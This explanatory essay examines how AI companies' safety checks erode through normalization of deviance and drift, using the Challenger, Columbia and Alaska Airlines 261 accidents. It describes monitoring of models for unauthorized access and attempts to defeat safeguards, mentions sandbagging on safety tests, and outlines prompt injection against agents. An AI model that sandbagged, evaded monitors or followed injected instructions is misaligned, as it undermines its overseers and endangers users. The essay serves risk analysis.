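# How small events and competition erode safety checks in AI companies

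## Safety checks in AI companies and what it means for them to erode

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put each new model through a series of safety checks. A safety check is any test, review, limit, monitor or right to stop work that is meant to catch a danger before it does harm. These are serious dangers, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, breaks into well-defended computer systems, or works around the people who supervise it. Most of these checks are only a few years old. The companies themselves design and run most of them, and usually decide what to do about the results.

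Spaceflight, aviation and other hazardous industries have used such checks for longer than AI companies have, and some of their checks weakened although nobody decided to weaken them. A test gets shorter, an exception becomes routine, or a repair is postponed to the next quarter. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warned early that AI developers could suffer organizational accidents like Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

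### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do when they become dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and companies that sign a European Union code of practice commit to much the same.

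Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the company must add stronger protection or halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have effective safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well, and must stop development until it has worked out what they should be. The company first classed a model as Critical in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model, Astra, could use the right tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no person guiding each step.

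The commitments in these frameworks differ a good deal. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability during testing. This commitment is important because if tests underestimate a model, the company may not notice that the model has crossed a threshold.

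### The checks and the people who run them

Capability tests come before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, describes two layers of them. Staff first run a broad set of automated tests, with score levels fixed in advance. A low score helps to rule out that the model has reached a threshold. Because a high score doesn't prove that it has, experts then probe the model by hand, and outside groups may run slower and more expensive trials. OpenAI treats any single round of results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what the model can do.

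Outsiders can't always tell who does this work inside a company. OpenAI gave the job of assessing catastrophic risks to a preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the team's disbanding in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Outside organizations also do some of the checking. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other research organizations would evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring.

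Monitoring covers what the tests miss, since testers can only try the situations they think of. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (the word fragments in which it writes) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

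That rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, not on those who want to stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, enough that somebody will sooner or later propose trimming it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 the company had added an automatic pause whenever a research model reaches the internet, and a control system that can cut off such a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If the control system becomes unavailable, output from these models also stops.

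Published safety reports let people outside the team and outside the company find errors in the reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to have its own experts draft a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The report covers what the models can do, which protections are in place and why the company thinks the remaining risk is worth taking. Anthropic must also list noteworthy cases in which its practice departed from the previous report. This requirement is probably the most useful one in the policy for studying erosion, because it makes Anthropic compare its practice over time, whereas most safety reports describe a single point in time.

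Incident response begins after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's governance framework describes a plan that starts with a signal from an automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how severe the event is, look for the root cause, fix it and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The purpose is to prevent the same thing from happening again. Companies can learn how to do this with the least harm from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either by luck or because the problem was caught just in time. Under OpenAI's plan, a written review of what the company learned is optional.

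Safety checks do little unless someone can stop the work. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members, must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to overrule the advisory group. Executives who can stop a release are also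 responsible for revenue and release dates, so they work under production pressure, which is the pressure that deadlines, budgets and rivals put on people who also have safety duties.

### Safety margin and erosion

The safety margin is the distance between how work is done now and the point at which an accident becomes likely. Engineers can calculate something like it for a bridge, but nobody can do so with confidence for an AI model. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a gap in scale between the model the company had tested and one that might be dangerous. A year later the company conceded that its techniques could not predict that buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. OpenAI uses the phrase "safety margins" for its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, which is sensible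 but leaves the size of the margin unknown.

Erosion is a gradual decline in what safety checks would catch, without anyone deciding to accept the greater risk. It can happen even when a check remains official policy and staff follow every step, because the test itself can become less effective. For example, a model might perform worse in a safety test than it would in real use, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging" and lists as a subject for research. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked.

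Three other things can look like erosion from outside. One is a repeal that the company argues for openly. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if protections fell short and adopted conditional commitments instead. It published its reasons, and its board had to approve the change. Critics may think the decision was wrong, and it may have raised the risk, but somebody made it and can be asked to defend it.

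Removing a useless check is different again, because it lets no more problems through. Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its early tests of model autonomy with ones it judged stronger. If that judgment was right, the change to the written rule improved protection.

Deliberate concealment means that someone knows a check has failed and hides it, such as a manager who deletes a bad test result. The remedies are audits, whistleblower protections, and penalties, but these do less against erosion, where every record may be accurate and everyone involved may be honest.

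Erosion is hardest to distinguish from open repeal. A company can announce ten small changes, each with a plausible reason, without ever arguing for their combined effect. Announcing every change is not enough to make them an open repeal if nobody considered and accepted that combined effect.

### Written procedure and actual practice

Whether a check has eroded depends on what people do, but outsiders mostly see what companies write. Safety researchers distinguish "work-as-imagined", the idealized sequence of steps in a procedure, from "work-as-done", what happens on the job. *Performance Analysis Technique* (2026), a paper on how workers follow procedures, takes these terms from the safety scholar Erik Hollnagel.

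When staff depart from a written procedure, they usually have good reasons. According to an article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, nobody can prescribe work exactly, even in principle, because the person writing the procedure has to imagine the conditions under which others will carry it out, and the real conditions differ. Staff therefore adapt, and often the work succeeds because they do, so not every departure should be treated as a violation. An adaptation becomes a problem when it weakens a check and the people who approve releases still believe that staff are following the written procedure.

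Anthropic has published a small example from its own record. Its log of policy changes includes an October 2024 review of where the company had not followed its policy to the letter (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all of the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

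The late tests got more attention than the missing techniques, as one would expect, since a missed date is easy to spot. But the missing techniques are closer to erosion as defined here, because a test without them can underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic responded to the lateness by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be true, but the longer interval also lets a model go twice as long between tests. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how fast models improve in those months.

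Companies have some ways to keep practice in line with written procedure. Anthropic takes anonymous reports of noncompliance from staff and has committed to commission an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked, so a company could pass every year with a test that no longer catches anything. The Future of Life Institute's panel called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It based this mostly on a mismatch between what leaders say in public and how their companies behave commercially and toward legislation, which is not direct evidence of how staff run tests.

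### An invented example: the shrinking test period

Suppose a company gives its safety team six weeks to test each new model. Because dates are tight, the manager in charge of each release cuts the test period by a tenth, ten releases in a row. After the first cut the team has 5.4 weeks. After the tenth it has 6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.1 weeks, roughly a third of the original period. Even the largest cut, the first, is only about four days. Each cut looks modest because managers compare the new schedule only with the previous one and never with the original.

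The team's ability to catch problems may fall more abruptly than its schedule shrinks. Suppose one of its tests is a three-week trial with human volunteers. The trial fits at the sixth release, when the team has 3.2 weeks. At the seventh it has 2.9 weeks, and losing those two days or so means it can't run the trial at all.

The same figures are compatible with no erosion. If the team automated its tests over those ten releases, two weeks of testing might now catch as much as six once did. OpenAI made a similar case in 2025, writing that more frequent releases require tests that scale, backed by periodic "deeper dives" to confirm that the quick tests still work. A shorter test period is therefore a reason to ask what the tests would catch. The deeper studies are especially worth watching, because they are slow and a busy team can put them off without missing a release.

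### Three claims about erosion

The case for expecting erosion in AI companies rests on three claims, and each could be wrong independently of the others.

The example above assumes that every change weakens safety checks and that nobody restores what earlier managers cut. Real companies also add checks, sometimes many at once, as OpenAI did in 2026. The claim that small events add up therefore needs evidence that checks are lost faster than companies add or restore them, or that the losses are concentrated where nobody is looking.

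Competition makes it hard for developers to resist skipping safety checks. A developer that runs a slow test immediately loses time and computing power, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals who would suffer from a shared disaster. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". However, companies do sometimes accept delay. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

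People misread a lack of early accidents as proof that checks are unnecessary. A period without accidents can mean that the checks work, that the danger was never great, or that it has not arrived yet. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that until then its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. If so, the lack of accidents in those years came largely from the models being weak, and it is little evidence of how well the checks would work on stronger ones.

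## Normalization of deviance: how a warning becomes accepted

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber seals (O-rings) meant to hold it in. Engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed NASA's decisions to keep flying to "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a warning sign, or a breach of a standard, as acceptable because no disaster has followed.

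Engineers find an anomaly, something the design did not allow for, analyze it and judge the risk acceptable. The next flight goes well, so the anomaly counts as normal experience, and only something worse will stand out. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which each accepted departure sets the baseline for the next. The cycle ends only when someone from outside intervenes or harm occurs.

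### The booster seals, flight by flight

Crews at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments. Each "field joint" between segments had two O-rings, a primary and a backup, with putty in front to shield them from heat. A similar joint held the nozzle. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, when the joint opened slightly under pressure. Thiokol had calculated that it would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same basic joint.

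| Flight | Damage to the seals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inch deep in a primary ring of a field joint | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Judged acceptable, on a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch |
| 15th, January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings of two field joints; first heat damage to a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
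| 17th, April 1985 | Erosion 0.171 inch deep in a nozzle's primary ring, which never sealed; erosion of the backup ring | A formal bar on launching, then a waiver for every later flight |
| 22nd, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint; soot past the primary rings of two field joints | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |

The commission's full table of inspections lists erosion, soot or heat damage on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen. One of the first nine flights lost its boosters at sea.

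Part of that rise came from a safety check. Before each launch, crews pumped air into the space between the two rings to check that they sealed. Because the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas jetted through each hole onto the ring behind it. As the test pressure at the nozzle joint went up, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted a leak test they could trust. That choice was defensible, but it made damaged seals routine.

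After the tenth flight, erosion of the O-ring seals went from a warning to an accepted risk in under two months. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still held pressure. On that basis, NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The gap between the worst damage predicted and the worst damage tested was about 5%. In later tests, a ring held pressure with 0.125 inch missing.

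On the seventeenth flight, a primary ring lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, but this one never did. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which was meant to hold up flights until engineers had either solved the problem or found good reason to think it would not recur. NASA blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure and required the higher pressure. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger's last. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, put it to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too.

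The warnings also got shorter as they moved up to NASA headquarters. The fifteenth flight had been the coldest so far, and Thiokol named low temperature as a factor in the damage. Its analysis filled an 18-page briefing at Marshall but only one chart at the headquarters review, and that chart did not mention temperature. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still trying to fix the joint. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

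### The night before the launch

On January 27, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Rubber stiffens in the cold and fills a gap more slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

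According to testimony before the Presidential Commission, NASA's managers objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, although he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Somebody pointed out that the October flight, at 75°F, had left soot behind a seal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, was sure that cold made things worse, but he could not quantify the effect.

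Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until it was clear that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which Thiokol could not do.

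Nobody had flown below 53°F. That lack of data would normally have been a reason to wait, but because the burden of proof had shifted that night, it weakened the case for waiting.

Both sides had access to better evidence. The managers compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern with temperature. Across all flights, damaged and undamaged, the field joints had shown heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. None of the four senior officials the commission asked, including the launch director, had heard of Thiokol's objection before liftoff.

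### Columbia's foam

NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. Sedlar and colleagues recount the 2003 findings of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA at first classed this as an in-flight anomaly, but as it kept happening without serious harm, officials downgraded it to an "action item" months before Columbia's final mission. During that launch, a piece of foam punched a hole in the leading edge of a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, 2003, killing another crew of seven.

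Officials had raised the amount of seal damage they would tolerate. They handled the foam differently, moving the same event to a less serious category so that it no longer required an explanation. The review also cites a study by Dillon and colleagues, who found that the number of anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions fell before each disaster. They think staff had stopped reporting familiar problems. Reports can also fall because engineers are fixing problems, but the main reason to favor the first explanation for the shuttle is that two known, fatal faults remained unfixed.

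Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years by then, and its subject was NASA itself.

### Did managers knowingly trade lives for the schedule?

Vaughan found that what she had taken for violations in the Challenger case were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", as she says in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She had started from the simpler explanation many people give for such accidents, that managers knew the danger and gambled. The commission's report made it look "like you had amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the "amoral calculator" as a decision-maker whose weighing of costs and benefits is so tainted by self-interest, money or politics that intentional wrongdoing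 or harm results. She had picked the three most controversial decisions for close study. About halfway through a year of reading some 5,000 pages of testimony, she realized that she "had made a tremendous mistake", as she put it in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

If Vaughan is right, the people who approved flights should have thought they had room to spare, whereas managers who were gambling would have privately thought the seals might fail and approved flights anyway. The Presidential Commission supports Vaughan on this point more than its reputation suggests. It concluded from testimony and letters written at the time that Marshall's booster managers believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded rings.

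Other parts of the record fit her account less well. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Everyone who testified about their own good faith did so after seven people had died, and had strong reason to remember it that way. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the commission's verdict by saying that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. The two theories disagree about whether they did know.

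Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years of gradual acceptance than for the final night, when managers heard a plain objection from the people who knew the joint best. But that night is hard to understand without those years, because by then Mulloy could cite 24 flights and a file of approved analyses against his critics' few photographs of soot.

### When the rule changes by proper procedure

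In December 1982 NASA formally conceded that the backup ring might not work once a booster reached high pressure. The joint therefore no longer met a program requirement that such systems survive a single failure. Officials with the proper authority signed a waiver of the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. It is hard to find deviance here in the sense of breaking a rule, and Vaughan thought the commission had mistaken a formal procedure for recklessness.

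NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the 1985 constraint never reached that level. But the concept of normalization of deviance should not depend on a lapse like that. If every form had gone to every office, the joint would have been just as dangerous, and the approvals just as misleading to the people who relied on them.

The concept can still work if deviance means a departure from the original engineering expectation that hot gas would never reach the rings. But engineers revise their expectations all the time and are often right to. Thiokol's tests on cut rings produced real knowledge, and a program that stopped for every surprise would never fly. So a departure should count as normalized deviance only if people accept it mainly because nothing bad has happened, without understanding why it occurs or what limits it.

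By that standard, the 1984 approval is a mixed case: it rested on a real calculation, but the margin was thin. The approvals after April 1985 are much clearer cases, because flights continued even though a ring had failed in a way the calculation had ruled out. The Presidential Commission found that neither organization fully understood how the joint sealed before the accident.

### Is the pattern visible only in hindsight?

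Anyone who works backward from an accident will find ignored memos. Vaughan's own study was "a retrospective analysis" of archives and interviews, as she says in the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018). Sociologists rarely study organizations that accepted an anomaly and never had an accident, so nobody knows how many there are.

In March 1984 George Morefield, an engineer at another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy that the Titan, an older military rocket, had a history similar to the shuttle booster's. Hot gas routinely broke through the putty and reached the single O-ring in each joint, but over a thousand joints had flown without a failure. Someone looking for normalized deviance in 1984 could have picked the Titan as an example. Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was riskier, and he gave technical reasons.

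Several warnings about the shuttle joint were written months or years before the accident, so they were not products of hindsight. A Marshall memo from January 1978 said that a poor seal could lead to "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that people could die if damage like April's occurred in a field joint. These memos show that some people saw the danger, but not that a manager could have picked them out from all the others. The official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the program.

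The failed prediction is better evidence. Nobody needed hindsight to see that the measured 0.171 was more than the predicted 0.090, or that damage had gone from occasional to almost constant. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning from past flights to Russian roulette. In 1985, someone could have detected that NASA was raising its limits as the damage increased. That would have justified stopping to find out why, even though nobody could have used it to predict which flight would fail.

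### Evidence from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for research on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries, and kept 33 of 147 papers, covering medicine, oil and gas, aviation, rail, nuclear power, firefighting and food processing. They identified seven recurring components. People get used to a risk, and this is more likely where output comes first, where procedures or workplaces are badly designed, and where leadership and the wider culture tolerate shortcuts. When nothing bad happens, this reinforces the habit, and the cycle continues if nobody responds to near misses.

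Experienced pilots described getting used to bad weather and took more risks in it than newer pilots did. Train drivers under pressure to run on time gradually changed how they read signals so they could go faster, which made them more likely to pass a red one. Several papers suggest that new protective equipment can encourage people to drop older precautions because they feel protected.

The collection is weak evidence. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual articles with no new data. Most of the others are case studies, analyses of incident reports or small sets of interviews, and the pilot and train findings each come from fewer than 30 people. The reviewers did not use a tool for rating quality because they thought such tools don't suit this kind of literature, and they treated a paper's presence in the databases as enough evidence of quality. Judging by their list of study types, no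 study compared organizations that had accidents with similar ones that didn't. The search terms also guaranteed that every paper would be about some kind of normalization. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the idea, but it can't be used to estimate how common the process is or how often it ends in disaster.

### Software agents and AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes and endorses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the concept to AI products. Rehberger writes about software agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as running code or sending messages. Agents have a known weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model may follow them. Companies still let agents act on untrusted text. This usually goes well, and Rehberger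 says that vendors and their customers then take the absence of a successful attack for good security and relax or drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time'".

The O-ring anomaly surprised NASA, whereas vendors have known about prompt injection all along, and some may have decided that useful agents are worth the risk. That would be a calculation, though not necessarily an amoral one. The gradual loss of human review, if it happens as Rehberger describes, fits normalization of deviance better because nobody has to decide on it. The passages Willison quotes describe a general trend and do not measure it at any company.

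Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, arguing that the companies themselves are prone to the process. They compare Challenger with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and find four mechanisms. Production pressure moves the burden of proof onto those who urge caution. "False assurance from prior success" means that people take the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety. "Structural secrecy", a term from Vaughan, means that the division of labor keeps safety information from people who could act on it, even when no one is hiding it, as when 18 pages became one chart. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, as at Boeing, where company employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

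They believe that all four mechanisms are now at work in AI companies, and that a company could complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the mechanisms work through those processes. The support for this varies widely. On production pressure, they write that the burden of proof has already reversed, as it did at NASA, but they rely on general writing about AI races and cite no record of a particular release decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alarms is evidence against such a reversal, at least on paper. On false assurance, they observe that companies treat a model's good test scores and uneventful release as validation of both the model and the tests.

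Barkett and colleagues support their claim of structural secrecy by citing safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly complained that products came first. That may be a serious problem, but if leaders heard a concern and overruled it, secrecy wasn't the cause. The case on oversight is stronger, because the companies write, run and enforce most of their own checks. "Erosion" is an odd word for it, though, because outside oversight of AI was never strong. NASA had a clear original standard, that no hot gas should reach the O-rings, so anyone could see when practice slipped from it. Much of AI development, as Barkett and colleagues say, has no mature standard, so common practice becomes the baseline.

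They acknowledge other limits. Full evidence of normalization exists only after a failure, so they can show that conditions in AI companies are consistent with the process, but not that it is happening. They note that resignations and revised policies would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and suggest telling the two apart by whether revisions follow new safety information or competitive events. They also admit that their theory was developed around hardware, where an inspector can measure a worn ring, while a model's faults are harder to see and to tell from its normal behavior.

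Their last concession about the companies is that people in AI talk about these dangers far more than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness doesn't help much if the organization stays the same. They offer little direct proof of this, but the Columbia accident is some evidence for it, because NASA kept flying with falling foam even after losing an earlier crew to a fault it had learned to accept.

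## Drift: how many local savings reduce the safety margin

Everyday work drifts toward the limit of safety when people make many local savings of cost and effort. This can shrink a safety margin without anyone noticing a problem, whereas NASA's engineers knew for years that hot gas was reaching the shuttle's seals and learned to accept it. For example, a planner stretches an inspection interval to fit a new timetable, and a crew elsewhere finds a quicker way to do a job. Each change makes sense to the people who make it, and the planner and the crew may never hear about each other's changes.

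### Rasmussen's three limits

The standard model of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen had studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and he distrusted the usual finding of "human error". Staff rarely follow written instructions exactly, so after an accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule. Rasmussen wanted to explain how the work as a whole had reached a state in which an ordinary slip could cause a disaster.

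In his diagram, three limits enclose the space in which people can work. The first is economic failure, where the work costs more than the company can afford. The second is unacceptable workload, where staff can't keep up. The third is unsafe performance, where an accident may follow.

A point inside this space represents how the organization currently works. The point moves constantly because conditions change from day to day and people try things out. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random movement alone has no overall direction, but managers push work away from economic failure and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the point toward unsafe performance. Rasmussen thinks it "very likely" that work will migrate to the limit of safe performance over time, and it may then cross that limit.

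He also drew a line short of the real safety limit to show where people believe the limit is, and called the gap between the two an error margin. Safety campaigns can push work back from the limit, but only while they continue.

The diagram has no units, so a company can't use it to measure how fast it is drifting or how much safety margin it has left. Cook and Rasmussen's *Going Solid* (2005), which applies the model to patient safety, presents it as a description of how organizations behave rather than as advice.

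### Why people don't see the safety limit

Companies find out fairly quickly when they are losing money or overworking their staff. The safety limit is harder to see, partly because hazardous industries use several layers of protection, so if one layer fails, the others hold and work carries on as before. Rasmussen's earlier paper *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* contrasts this with driving through Paris at rush hour, where a mistake has immediate effects and the driver can correct it. In a plant with many backups, savings are visible at once, but a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, until one more failure sets off an accident.

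The limit also moves, because how far one person can safely go depends on what others have done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles and the ship carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Berth design had led to a change in the docking procedure, and managers were pressing the crew for time. These people worked in separate departments and companies, and none of them could see everything the others had done. Rasmussen argues that in cases like this, removing the final trigger does little good, because some other event will very likely set off an accident later.

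### Practical drift and drift into failure

Units of an organization can also drift apart without any of them coming close to a limit. In 1994 two US Air Force fighters patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that their pilots had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people aboard. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text on safety, lists several contributing failures: the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had partly failed, the fighter pilots communicated poorly, and the US forces in the area had not coordinated well. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an organizational theorist and former military engineer, called the process behind the shootdown practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

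*The Anatomy of Drift*, from Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, summarizes Snook's argument about units that share a set of rules but mostly work apart. Each unit adapts the rules until they are practical for its own conditions. This can go on for years without harm, and every unit may work better for it. Problems arise when the units suddenly have to rely on one another, because each expects the others to follow the rules as written.

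In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker applied Rasmussen's idea to aviation and called it "drift into failure". He argues that an airline that does a maintenance job less often can count the hours it has saved but not how much safety it has given up. As long as the planes land, the decision looks safe, and the new practice becomes the baseline for the next saving. Regulators and committees also contribute by approving one reasonable step at a time. Dekker doubts that incident reports would catch the drift, because staff report departures from normal work, and by then the practice is normal.

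### Simulating Rasmussen's model

Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer simulation. They report in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* that the simulation reproduced the behavior he described in various scenarios, including organizations that end up "flirting with the margin" at very high risk of catastrophe.

*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation that puts safety on a single scale and merges cost and workload into one opposing pressure. Because nobody knows where the real safety limit is, the organization sets a margin somewhat short of it. When work crosses the margin without an accident, managers pull back, but they also conclude that the risk was acceptable and move the margin closer to the real limit. They then feel less pressure to be careful, so work moves closer to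 the limit too, and the next harmless crossing shifts the margin again. Expectations of efficiency also rise, so an earlier saving becomes the new minimum.

Nizar and colleagues adapted the model to a shipping company and ran it 100 times for each set of conditions. When managers on shore saw only some of the shortcuts crews took, the company averaged 0.40 accidents in a one-year run and 8.56 in a ten-year run, roughly twice as many per year. When managers saw all the shortcuts, the ten-year average was 4.99.

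Both simulations show that the mechanism is coherent, since a few plausible rules produce drift without any manager in the model choosing it. The simulations are not evidence that real organizations behave this way, because the modelers wrote the pressures and the moving margin into the equations. Nizar and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their variables on theoretical grounds and used no data from actual ships.

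### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Airlines must record their maintenance intervals, so crash investigators can trace them step by step. On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. In the tail of these planes, a motor turns a long screw inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that helps keep the nose level. The nut's threads had worn until they sheared off, and the design had no backup. In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the wear to insufficient greasing.

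Two routine jobs protected the threads. Mechanics greased the screw and, less often, did an "end play check", measuring how far the screw could move inside the nut. A looser fit meant the threads had worn more. Over the years, Alaska Airlines lengthened the intervals for both jobs.

| Year | Greasing interval, in flight hours | What the airline changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | Starting program: greasing at every second "B check", a routine maintenance visit |
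| 1987 | 500 | Greasing at every B check |
| 1988 | 1,000 | No more B checks; greasing at every eighth "A check", a smaller visit every 125 hours |
| 1991 | 1,200 | A checks every 150 hours |
| 1994 | 1,600 | A checks every 200 hours |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | Greasing every eight months, with no limit in flight hours |

The NTSB could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had offered for the extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1991 and 1994, the instruction still called for greasing the screw at every eighth A check, but the A checks had moved further apart. For the 1996 extension, the airline cited the manufacturer, which by then recommended greasing every 3,600 hours.

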